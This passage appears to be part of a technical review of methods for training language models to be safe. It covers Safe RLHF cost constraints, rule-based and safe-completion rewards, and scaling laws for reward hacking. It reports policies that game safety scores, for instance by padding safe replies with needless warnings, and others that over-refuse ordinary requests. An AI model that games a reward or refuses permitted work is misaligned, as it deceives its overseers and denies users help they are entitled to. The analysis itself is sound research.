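Training then follows the Lagrangian method, with this update for the multiplier λ:

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

In the later rounds the step size α was 0.04. Suppose the average cost is −1 and the limit is −3, so the policy is over the limit by 2. If the multiplier λ is 2, it rises by 17% in one update. If it is 0.5, it rises by 4%, and if it is 0.1, by 0.8%. The update rule keeps λ above zero, but if a policy stays within the limit for a long time and then starts to exceed it, λ will have become small, so the penalty will be weak at first and grow slowly.

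### What the training achieved

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters that often complied with harmful requests. They ran three rounds of training, and in each they collected new replies and labels and trained a new reward model and cost model. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version of the language model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

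On the researchers' own test prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final policy scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The prompts were all single-turn, so the results don't measure harm that builds up over a conversation.

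The researchers also trained a policy on the single overall preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF.

A closer alternative to Safe RLHF is to give the cost a fixed weight, which needs no multiplier. The researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the replies with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

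This is decent evidence for adjusting the weight during training, though the comparison isn't quite even. Nobody tried a weight between 2 and 5, where the balance shifted. Safe RLHF also has its own settings, and the researchers changed the limit, step size and starting multiplier between rounds.

### Does pairwise training spoil the cost model?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the cost model itself is faulty. When annotators compare two harmless replies, they still have to rank one as more harmful, and training raises that reply's cost. A prompt with k replies has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety marks, so the comparisons could outweigh the marks and give a safe reply a positive cost.

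They support this with a small calculation that uses five replies, which give ten comparisons and five marks. One safe reply has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the comparisons rank a second safe reply as more harmful. The loss is lowest when the second reply has a cost of about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

The calculation doesn't match the loss in *Safe RLHF*, which counts the safety marks of both replies in every comparison. Ten comparisons therefore include ten marks for the second reply, and the cost that best fits them is −0.45, on the safe side. The calculation also fixes the first reply's cost at −0.9. If training can lower that cost to −6, it can put the second reply's at −3 and satisfy the ranking and the marks almost perfectly. Pairwise training may still cause trouble in a real network, where replies share parameters, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it must.

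Pandit and colleagues' measurements are harder to dismiss. They ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled replies from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe replies, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data, flagged 526 of the unsafe replies and only 22 of the safe ones.

These figures put the accuracy of the Safe RLHF cost model at 57.8%, whereas *Safe RLHF* reports between 84.5% and 95.6% for its cost models. Pandit and colleagues don't explain the gap. The zero point may have shifted. A model that ranked replies well but gave them all too high a cost would catch every unsafe reply and flag nearly all the safe ones, which is the pattern seen here. Moving the cut-off would then correct many of these errors without retraining.

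Pandit and colleagues also say that the old cost model reacts to alarming words regardless of context. In their example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The reply said that picking a lock without a lockpick is impossible and suggested calling a locksmith, but the old cost model rated it unsafe. The explanation may be right, but the example is weak evidence for it, because a cost model that flags nine safe replies in ten will flag many whether or not they contain alarming words. A fairer test would compare the model's ratings of each reply and of a version with the same meaning but milder words.

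Their replacement is a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, without using comparisons. They built it from a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, training only its last six layers and a new output layer on 2,500 labelled examples. Many of these were harmless replies containing alarming words. The labels don't depend on the user's intent, and any information that could help someone do harm counts as unsafe. The full answer about cleaning products therefore counts as unsafe even when the user is a chemistry student.

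*Safe RLHF* had also reported that a safety classifier was much less effective as the cost than the paper's own cost model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the classifiers had different training data and starting models. But they make it hard to conclude that classification is better than comparison in general.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit and colleagues also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Write J_r for average helpfulness, J_c for average cost and d for the limit. Training then maximizes

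J_r − λ × max(J_c − d, 0)

In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of harm and a 1% limit, this penalty can single out the policy that answers half the time, which no ordinary fixed weight could do. With λ = 40, that policy scores 0.55, always answering scores 0.50, and always refusing scores 0.20. The same policy scores highest for any λ above 35, so in principle the developer only has to set λ high enough.

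In practice, a high λ can still make replies much less helpful. This happened at λ = 30 in one of Pandit and colleagues' experiments, although the cost model rated every reply safe. A likely reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches, and an estimate can exceed the limit by chance and trigger the full penalty.

The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about the policy that maximizes this objective. If helpfulness scores are never larger than R in size, then λ ≥ R/ε guarantees that the policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that average helpfulness is never negative. If scores can run from −R to R, the condition becomes λ ≥ 2R/ε. By this condition, with λ = 20, the main setting, and scores between −10 and 10, ε is 1. The cost only runs from 0 to 1, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy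 that training leaves short of the optimum.

To separate the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty. People then judged the policies' replies to JailbreakBench's 200 prompts, which are meant to get past safety training.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
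| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above the limit only | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed, above the limit only | 91.5% | 85.5% |

WildGuard, an outside classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. Each change helped, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But there was only one policy per combination, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs, which was large in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

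The advantage over Safe RLHF was smaller on a broader set of 1,172 prompts that Pandit and colleagues wrote or chose. Human judges preferred the new policy 54.4% of the time for helpfulness and 59.5% for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win.

The baseline, a Safe RLHF policy, gave unsafe replies to 43% of the JailbreakBench prompts, although the original Safe RLHF paper reported 2.45% on its own test. The two tests used different prompts, and the policies and judges may also have differed. The difference in prompts matters because a limit on average cost covers only the mix of prompts that a developer trains on.

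### Harm that an average hides

Under any limit on average cost, replies to safe prompts can offset harmful replies to dangerous ones, and an unbounded cost makes this easier. Suppose nine safe replies have a cost of −4 each and a harmful one has a cost of +6. Their average is −3, the limit in Safe RLHF's later rounds. The policy can stay within the limit without changing the harmful reply if it makes the safe ones look a little safer, for instance by adding unnecessary warnings.

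Pandit and colleagues' penalty doesn't prevent this during training, because it averages the costs first and then checks whether the average is over the limit. If the penalty instead takes each reply's excess before averaging, the harmful reply is 9 over the limit and the others are 0 over, so the average excess is 0.9 and the penalty applies. A developer can also average the costs of several replies to the same prompt, take the excess for each prompt, and then average over prompts. This adds little work in GRPO, which already samples several replies to each prompt. It stops low costs on one prompt from offsetting high costs on another, but a finite penalty still lets the policy exceed the limit where the gain in helpfulness is large enough.

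For each of 80 prompts, Pandit and colleagues sampled ten replies, penalized each one separately for any excess cost, and kept the one with the highest helpfulness after the penalty. An expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen replies safe when the team used its own policy and cost model, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

### Testing a policy before accepting it

A policy may meet a limit on average cost in training only by luck on the prompts it saw. Chittepu and colleagues therefore hold some prompts back and train the policy on the rest, under a stricter requirement that the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation stay within the limit. They then run a statistical test on the held-out prompts. If the test can't show with the chosen confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the procedure returns no policy, and the developer might go back to the original model.

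The test computes an upper bound on the average cost:

upper bound = sample mean + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of held-out prompts, and t depends on the confidence level. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.10. Against a limit of 0, a policy with a mean cost of −0.2 passes and one with a mean of −0.05 fails.

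Chittepu and colleagues tried the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times, allowing a 10% chance of accepting a policy over the limit. None of the 30 policies exceeded the limit. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed, so the result only just supports the guarantee. All 30 candidates also passed the held-out test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a bad policy.

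Another experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and five limits, with one run at each. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, the new policy won 46 and lost 29 for harmlessness, and won 55 and lost 30 for helpfulness, so the stricter training didn't appear to reduce helpfulness.

The limits are hard to interpret, however. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, leaving the safety marks out of its loss, so its zero is arbitrary. If training had made every cost 10 points higher, a policy that passed with a limit of −9 could fail with a limit of 0. The test shows that the average cost is below the limit, but not that the limit separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

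The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release or users may reword them to avoid detection.

### If the cost model is wrong

All these methods control the cost model's score. To see what that says about actual harm, take a cost model that simply flags a reply or passes it. Measured on the final policy's own replies,

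harm rate = share flagged + harmful share passed − harmless share flagged

A limit controls only the share of replies that the cost model flags. If a policy has 1% of its replies flagged, all of them correctly, and another 4% are harmful but pass, the true harm rate is 5%. A held-out test would also give a rate of about 1%, because it relies on the same cost model. Testing more prompts would reduce the margin of error around that estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

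Pandit and colleagues tested their cost model on 1,000 replies from the policy they had trained against it. The cost model passed 898 of them as safe, and human experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. Even if the policy had stopped writing everything the cost model flagged, roughly 6% of its replies would still have been unsafe.

A cost model can also err by flagging safe replies, which leads to over-refusal. If it flags nine in ten safe replies, a policy can meet a strict cost limit only by producing the few kinds of reply that pass, whether or not they are helpful.

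A constraint is useful even with an imperfect cost model, because it lets a developer state a limit openly, adjust the penalty automatically and see when training has missed the target. But supporting a claim about harm requires fresh labels on the final policy's replies. The 2.45% in *Safe RLHF* meets this requirement because crowdworkers read the replies, but an average cost below −3 does not. Chittepu and colleagues' test would work just as well with human labels in place of cost scores. People would have to label every held-out reply, and the guarantee would then cover what they consider harmful.

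## Training experiments: rewards that grade the answer against written rules

Human labels go out of date whenever a developer changes its safety specification, and they reflect the labelers' habits as well as the rules. In one OpenAI project, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Developers can instead write the specification as explicit rules, have a language model check each reply against them, and build the reward from the results.

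### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach. Its example specification covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each kind of request one of three responses. The model should comply with safe requests, including those that only sound dangerous. It should refuse requests for criminal advice with a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user talks about suicide, it should acknowledge their feelings before declining to describe methods.

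Mu and colleagues found that language models are better at judging narrow statements than at rating a reply against a long specification. So they broke the rules into propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology", "the reply criticizes the user" and "the reply provides at least part of what the user asked for". Another language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a given prompt and reply. They chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

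The reward adds these probabilities, φ, to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

There are about 20 terms for each of the three treatments. To fit the weights w, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. Whenever the rules rank reply a above reply b, the loss is

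max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

where R is the total reward. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the forbidden answer 2.0 and the perfect refusal 0.5. Without the rules the loss is 2.5, and it reaches zero only when the rules put the refusal at least 2.5 points ahead. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so changing a rule is much cheaper than collecting new labels.

The result is still a weighted sum, with a separate weight for each rule. If the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer much higher than it scored any forbidden answer in the fitting data, that answer can still get the highest total reward. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. This generally led to more over-refusal, although the largest weights produced a policy about as safe as one trained on human safety labels.

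The grader needs to be accurate. On 518 replies that the researchers labelled themselves, the largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 44%. When they trained policies with graders of different sizes, the policies were about equally safe, but those trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests.

### How the rules compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues compared three large policies: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained with human safety labels, and one trained with the rules. Team members judged replies to 353 prompts without knowing which policy had produced each reply. The team also ran Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, on replies to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

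| Training | Safe replies, judged by people | Safe requests not refused, judged by people | Safe replies on WildChat, judged by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The main claim for the rules is based on the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. But the policy trained with no safety data scored 95.8, only slightly more than one standard error below the rules. F1 counts a percentage point of unsafe replies as no worse than a point of unnecessary refusals, and most of the 353 prompts were harmless, which probably made a high safety score easy to reach. On the unsafe WildChat prompts, the policy trained with the rules wrote far fewer unsafe replies than the one trained only for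 helpfulness, but about four times as many as the one trained on human labels.

The human-label baseline was also a second attempt, because the first policy trained on those labels refused every safe request in the test. Annotators had ranked many good refusals highly, but only a third of the safe prompts had a bad refusal to compare against, so the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a poor refusal to each safe prompt's comparisons. Rules avoid this failure because the grader penalizes an unnecessary refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

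OpenAI wrote the specification, trained the grader and supplied the human judges. Some of the automatic tests also reused the propositions from training, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the same errors could therefore appear in both. Llama Guard, a partial outside check, ranked the three policies in the same order for safety.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a simpler reward in the same style, with fixed points instead of fitted weights. On a harmful prompt, a safe reply earns 1.5. On a sensitive prompt that the model should answer, a reply earns 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for complying. If the reward is the sum of these points, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt earns 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal.

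### From refusing requests to limiting answers

Mu and colleagues' rules first sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, which works badly for dual-use questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the first in full but refused the second, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

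Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, grades the model's answer rather than the user's request. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has its own specification of what makes a reply unsafe. Under OpenAI's old specification for illicit wrongdoing, the model had to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, a reply is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and new ideas for wrongdoing can all count. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not highly actionable advice.

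The user's intent still matters in one case. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it could give anyone else.

Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the specification, then chooses a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. A judge removes examples with unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to reproduce the reasoning and replies in the remaining examples without seeing the specification.

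The second stage is reinforcement learning, with two reward models that score the final reply. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the specification, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline, low-severity one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

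r = h × s

### What the product rewards

The table applies this formula to the three replies about cleaning products and three more invented ones.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
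| Poison recipe | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0 |

The product ranks the partial answer first and gives both the poison recipe and the bare refusal a reward of 0, however helpful the recipe is to the person who asked. If a policy's replies to a prompt were all recipes or bare refusals, every reward would be 0, and the group would give an algorithm like GRPO no training signal. Credit for indirect helpfulness prevents this, because even a slightly useful refusal then scores higher than the recipe.

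Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety specification, but the formula enforces the specification strictly only when the safety score s is zero. The borderline answer violates the specification to some extent and still earns a higher reward than the perfectly safe refusal, 0.45 to 0.40. At these levels of helpfulness, it earns more than the refusal whenever its safety score is above 0.44.

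Rewriting the product shows how it relates to the earlier weighted sum:

h × s = h − h × (1 − s)

This is helpfulness minus a penalty for the safety shortfall, and the penalty's weight is h, which never exceeds 1. If s were one minus the probability of harm, an answer with h = 0.9 would beat a refusal worth 0.2 until its probability of harm reached 78%. With the weight of 35 used earlier, the cut-off was 2%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because s is meant to reflect severity and a definite violation should get 0 rather than a small deduction. But it means that the reward's strictness depends almost entirely on how readily the safety model gives a 0. If that model gave a forbidden answer with h = 0.9 a score of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the answer would earn 0.45 on average and again beat the refusal.

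To make the reward stricter, a developer could square the safety score, which would lower the borderline answer's reward to 0.225, or set every safety score below some threshold to 0. Both changes would also increase over-refusal, as a larger penalty for harm does. There is a case for keeping the product unchanged, because intermediate scores are supposed to mark minor violations, and a very useful answer with a minor violation may be better for most users than a refusal.

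### The controlled comparison

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One model had refusal training and the other had both stages of safe-completion training. The architecture, the other training data and the amount of safety training were the same. Because the second model had both stages, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the product reward and how much from the new examples in the first stage.

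The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and graded the replies. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the other two groups, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably of low severity. A reward that multiplies scores could produce this pattern by letting helpful borderline answers outscore safer ones, but other parts of the training could also produce it.

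On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe replies rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a full point on malicious prompts without telling the user anything they asked for. That may still be an improvement, but the training rewarded this kind of indirect help.

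Outside reviewers provide more independent evidence. Three to five of them compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's specification or knowing which model wrote which reply. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave it a third fewer ratings of "unsafe", the lowest of four grades. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30% of the time.

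Yuan and colleagues also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones to detect over-refusal. The two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model's safe replies scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

### The comparison between o3 and GPT-5

The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the human comparison, the share of replies rated safe or borderline safe rose from 85% to 90%, and reviewers found GPT-5's reply more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%. But both models were products in public use, and they differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as safety training, so we can't tell from these results how much safe-completion training contributed.

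On the biological prompts, a grader that hadn't seen the specification rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderate or high in severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Writing more mildly unsafe replies would lower this percentage without reducing serious harm, but that can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 was also safer overall on these prompts. Yuan and colleagues also measured severity across all replies to the main set of prompts, including safe ones, and again found a shift towards milder harm.

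OpenAI developed both models, wrote the specifications and supplied the automatic graders for these tests. The main safety grader checked replies against the same kind of specification used in training, so a gap in the specification could go unnoticed in both training and testing. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence of whether such gaps exist, though OpenAI also chose the prompts and organized the review. In a companion post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI says it used the method in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, and presents it as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards.

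### A cap on unsafe replies

Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for replies that follow the rules and are more helpful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives formulas for safety training on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The safety judge is Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe and can also detect refusals.

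The simpler of the two rewards was 1 if the guard called both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. All the training prompts were harmful, so nothing discouraged refusal. The other reward, called hybrid, started from a general helpfulness score. An unsafe reply could get at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, whatever its helpfulness score. These are the results without the model's reasoning mode:

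| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Its math, coding and science scores barely changed, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem either.

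The hybrid reward produced a much more useful policy, but its measured safety depended on the judge. WildGuard classified 1.9% of its replies as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B, a larger model from Alibaba, classified 13.5% as unsafe. The report's summary of the results quotes WildGuard's figures. To its credit, the report kept Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, out of the final safety tests. In reasoning mode, the hybrid policy's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

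The caps rank individual replies with ordinary safe ones first, refusals second and unsafe ones last, as long as ordinary safe replies score above −5. But the policy learns from average rewards, so it can still favor risking an unsafe reply over refusing. If an ordinary safe answer scores 0 and an attempt to answer has probability p of being unsafe, the attempt earns −10p on average, which beats a refusal at −5 whenever p is below 50%. Lowering the cap on unsafe replies to −100 would reduce that threshold to 5%, but harsher penalties usually increase over-refusal.

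### A different reward for each type of prompt

The rewards for GPT-5 and the hybrid policy score every safety-related reply for both helpfulness and safety. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, instead use one score or the other, depending on the prompt. Their method is called TARS, and they tried it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reward is

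r = format × safety, for harmful prompts  
r = format × helpfulness, for harmless prompts

where "format" is 1 if the reasoning has the right markers around it and 0 otherwise. For safety, they used OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. An answer earns 1 if its highest harm score is below 0.1, and one minus that score otherwise. The helpfulness score comes from a general reward model. Neither looks at the reasoning.

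When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the replies became much shorter, and the model also refused harmless requests. A refusal, a blank reply or an unrelated remark about cocktails could all earn the full safety reward. Adding harmless prompts prevented the collapse, and adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous reduced refusals further.

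Dual-use questions are hard to fit into this scheme because someone must label each prompt either harmful or harmless. The refusal gets the highest reward if the question about cleaning products is labeled harmful, and the full answer does if it is labeled harmless. The safe partial answer gets the second-highest reward under either label.

The partial answer can still win if the policy can't tell which heading a question belongs to. Let q be the share of such questions that count as harmful. The average reward for a reply is then

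q × safety + (1 − q) × helpfulness

and with the original scores the partial answer comes first for any q between 25% and 87.5%. For prompts like these, the mix of training data works like the weights in a weighted sum. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, and the policies became safer and refused more as it rose.

At the same level of safety, the TARS policies refused less than policies trained on fixed examples or trained without reasoning. The tests covered only single replies, some of them to prompts that attack software had generated to get past the training. The evidence for splitting the reward is weaker. Kim and colleagues recommend it over scoring every prompt with the general reward model, but in their comparison both methods gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and refusal. Splitting the reward mainly allowed a wider choice of points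 along that trade-off.

### Separate scores for reasoning and answer

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that models refuse too much partly because their reasoning seldom explores what a suspicious prompt might mean. Their method, SEAR, rewards the model for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning and then writing a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its Moderation API harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is one minus its own harm score. On harmless prompts, SEAR rewards helpfulness.

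They first added the two scores and gave every token in the output the total. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well beyond what the method needed. The harmful reasoning also appeared on harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful.

A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. Suppose all eight answers in a group have a safety score of 1, but four have a reasoning score of 0.1 and the other four have 0.2. The advantages are then −1 and +1, and the reasoning scores alone determine what the policy learns.

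Kim and Kumar then left out replies whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This reversed the effect, and the reasoning became less harmful over time. In the starting model, harmful reasoning usually led to a harmful answer. If one output scores 0.3 for reasoning and 0.4 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 0.9, the totals are 0.7 and 0.9. Training therefore favours everything in the second output, including the cautious reasoning the developers wanted to discourage.

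The version that worked gives the reasoning tokens only the reasoning score and the answer tokens only the answer score. GRPO computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each part. In the same example, training makes the first output's reasoning more likely and the second output's answer more likely. The reasoning became more harmful in a controlled way, while the answers stayed safe and the model remained helpful on harmless prompts.

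Kim and Kumar summarize the trade-off with the quadratic mean of two rates, the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the version with one summed score and 0.892 for training on answer safety alone. The quadratic mean is an odd choice because it favours uneven results. Rates of 1 and 0.5 give 0.79, while two rates of 0.75 give 0.75. To reduce the variation between training runs, Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs for each method. This makes the final models steadier, but it leaves only one model per method, so there is no measure of how much the scores would vary if they repeated the whole procedure.

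They also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On two sets of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers then averaged safety scores of 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.894 and 0.798 for the version with one summed score. These differences are small, and the scores came from the same Moderation API that had provided the safety reward.

In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model works through a plan to blackmail someone with intimate images in its reasoning, then declines to help in its answer. Their reward counts this as a success because it scores only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues' reward models do the same, whereas the Qwen rewards also penalize unsafe reasoning. Scoring only the answer is defensible when a company hides the reasoning from users. But anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read its reasoning, and for those users SEAR's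 reward encourages some of the text that safety training is supposed to prevent.

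## Training experiments: how policies exploit a safety score

Cost models, graders and moderation services all pass some harmful replies. When one of them supplies the reward, training does not directly discourage those replies and may make them more common.

Suppose that 90% of a policy's replies to harmful prompts are harmless, 9% are harmful replies that the judge catches, and 1% are harmful replies that it passes. If training eliminated the 9% and spread their probability proportionally over the rest, the harmful replies that pass would grow to 1.1%, because the judge scores them the same as harmless ones. But training can't adjust the probability of each reply separately. Weight changes that make one poison recipe less likely tend to make similar recipes less likely too, including some that the judge would pass, so the 1% may shrink. It may also grow well beyond 1.1% if the judge scores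 the recipes it passes slightly higher than a refusal.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J₁ for a policy's average under the true reward and J₂ for its average under the proxy, the substitute used in training. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

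J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a homeowner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter. If the owner rewards cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic, the reward never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. But this fix fails if the robot can randomize. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and earns 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, is worth 0.5 and earns 0.5, so the worse robot earns more.

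Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They prove that when policies can randomize freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy. Since a language model normally randomizes, almost any safety score is hackable in this sense. The definition is very strict, though, because such a change counts whether or not training would find it, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

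*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what a developer would notice. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, a policy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. Under it, a chatbot that becomes safer overall while one kind of harmful reply becomes more common would not count as reward hacking, so a developer who cares about that kind of reply has to measure it separately.

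### How far to optimize

The best-known measurements of the problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labelers. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and scored those policies with the gold model.

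The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score fitted

R = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is back where it started at a divergence of 55. Between those points the policy gets steadily worse, but a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

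Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

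*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of data was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper bound on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

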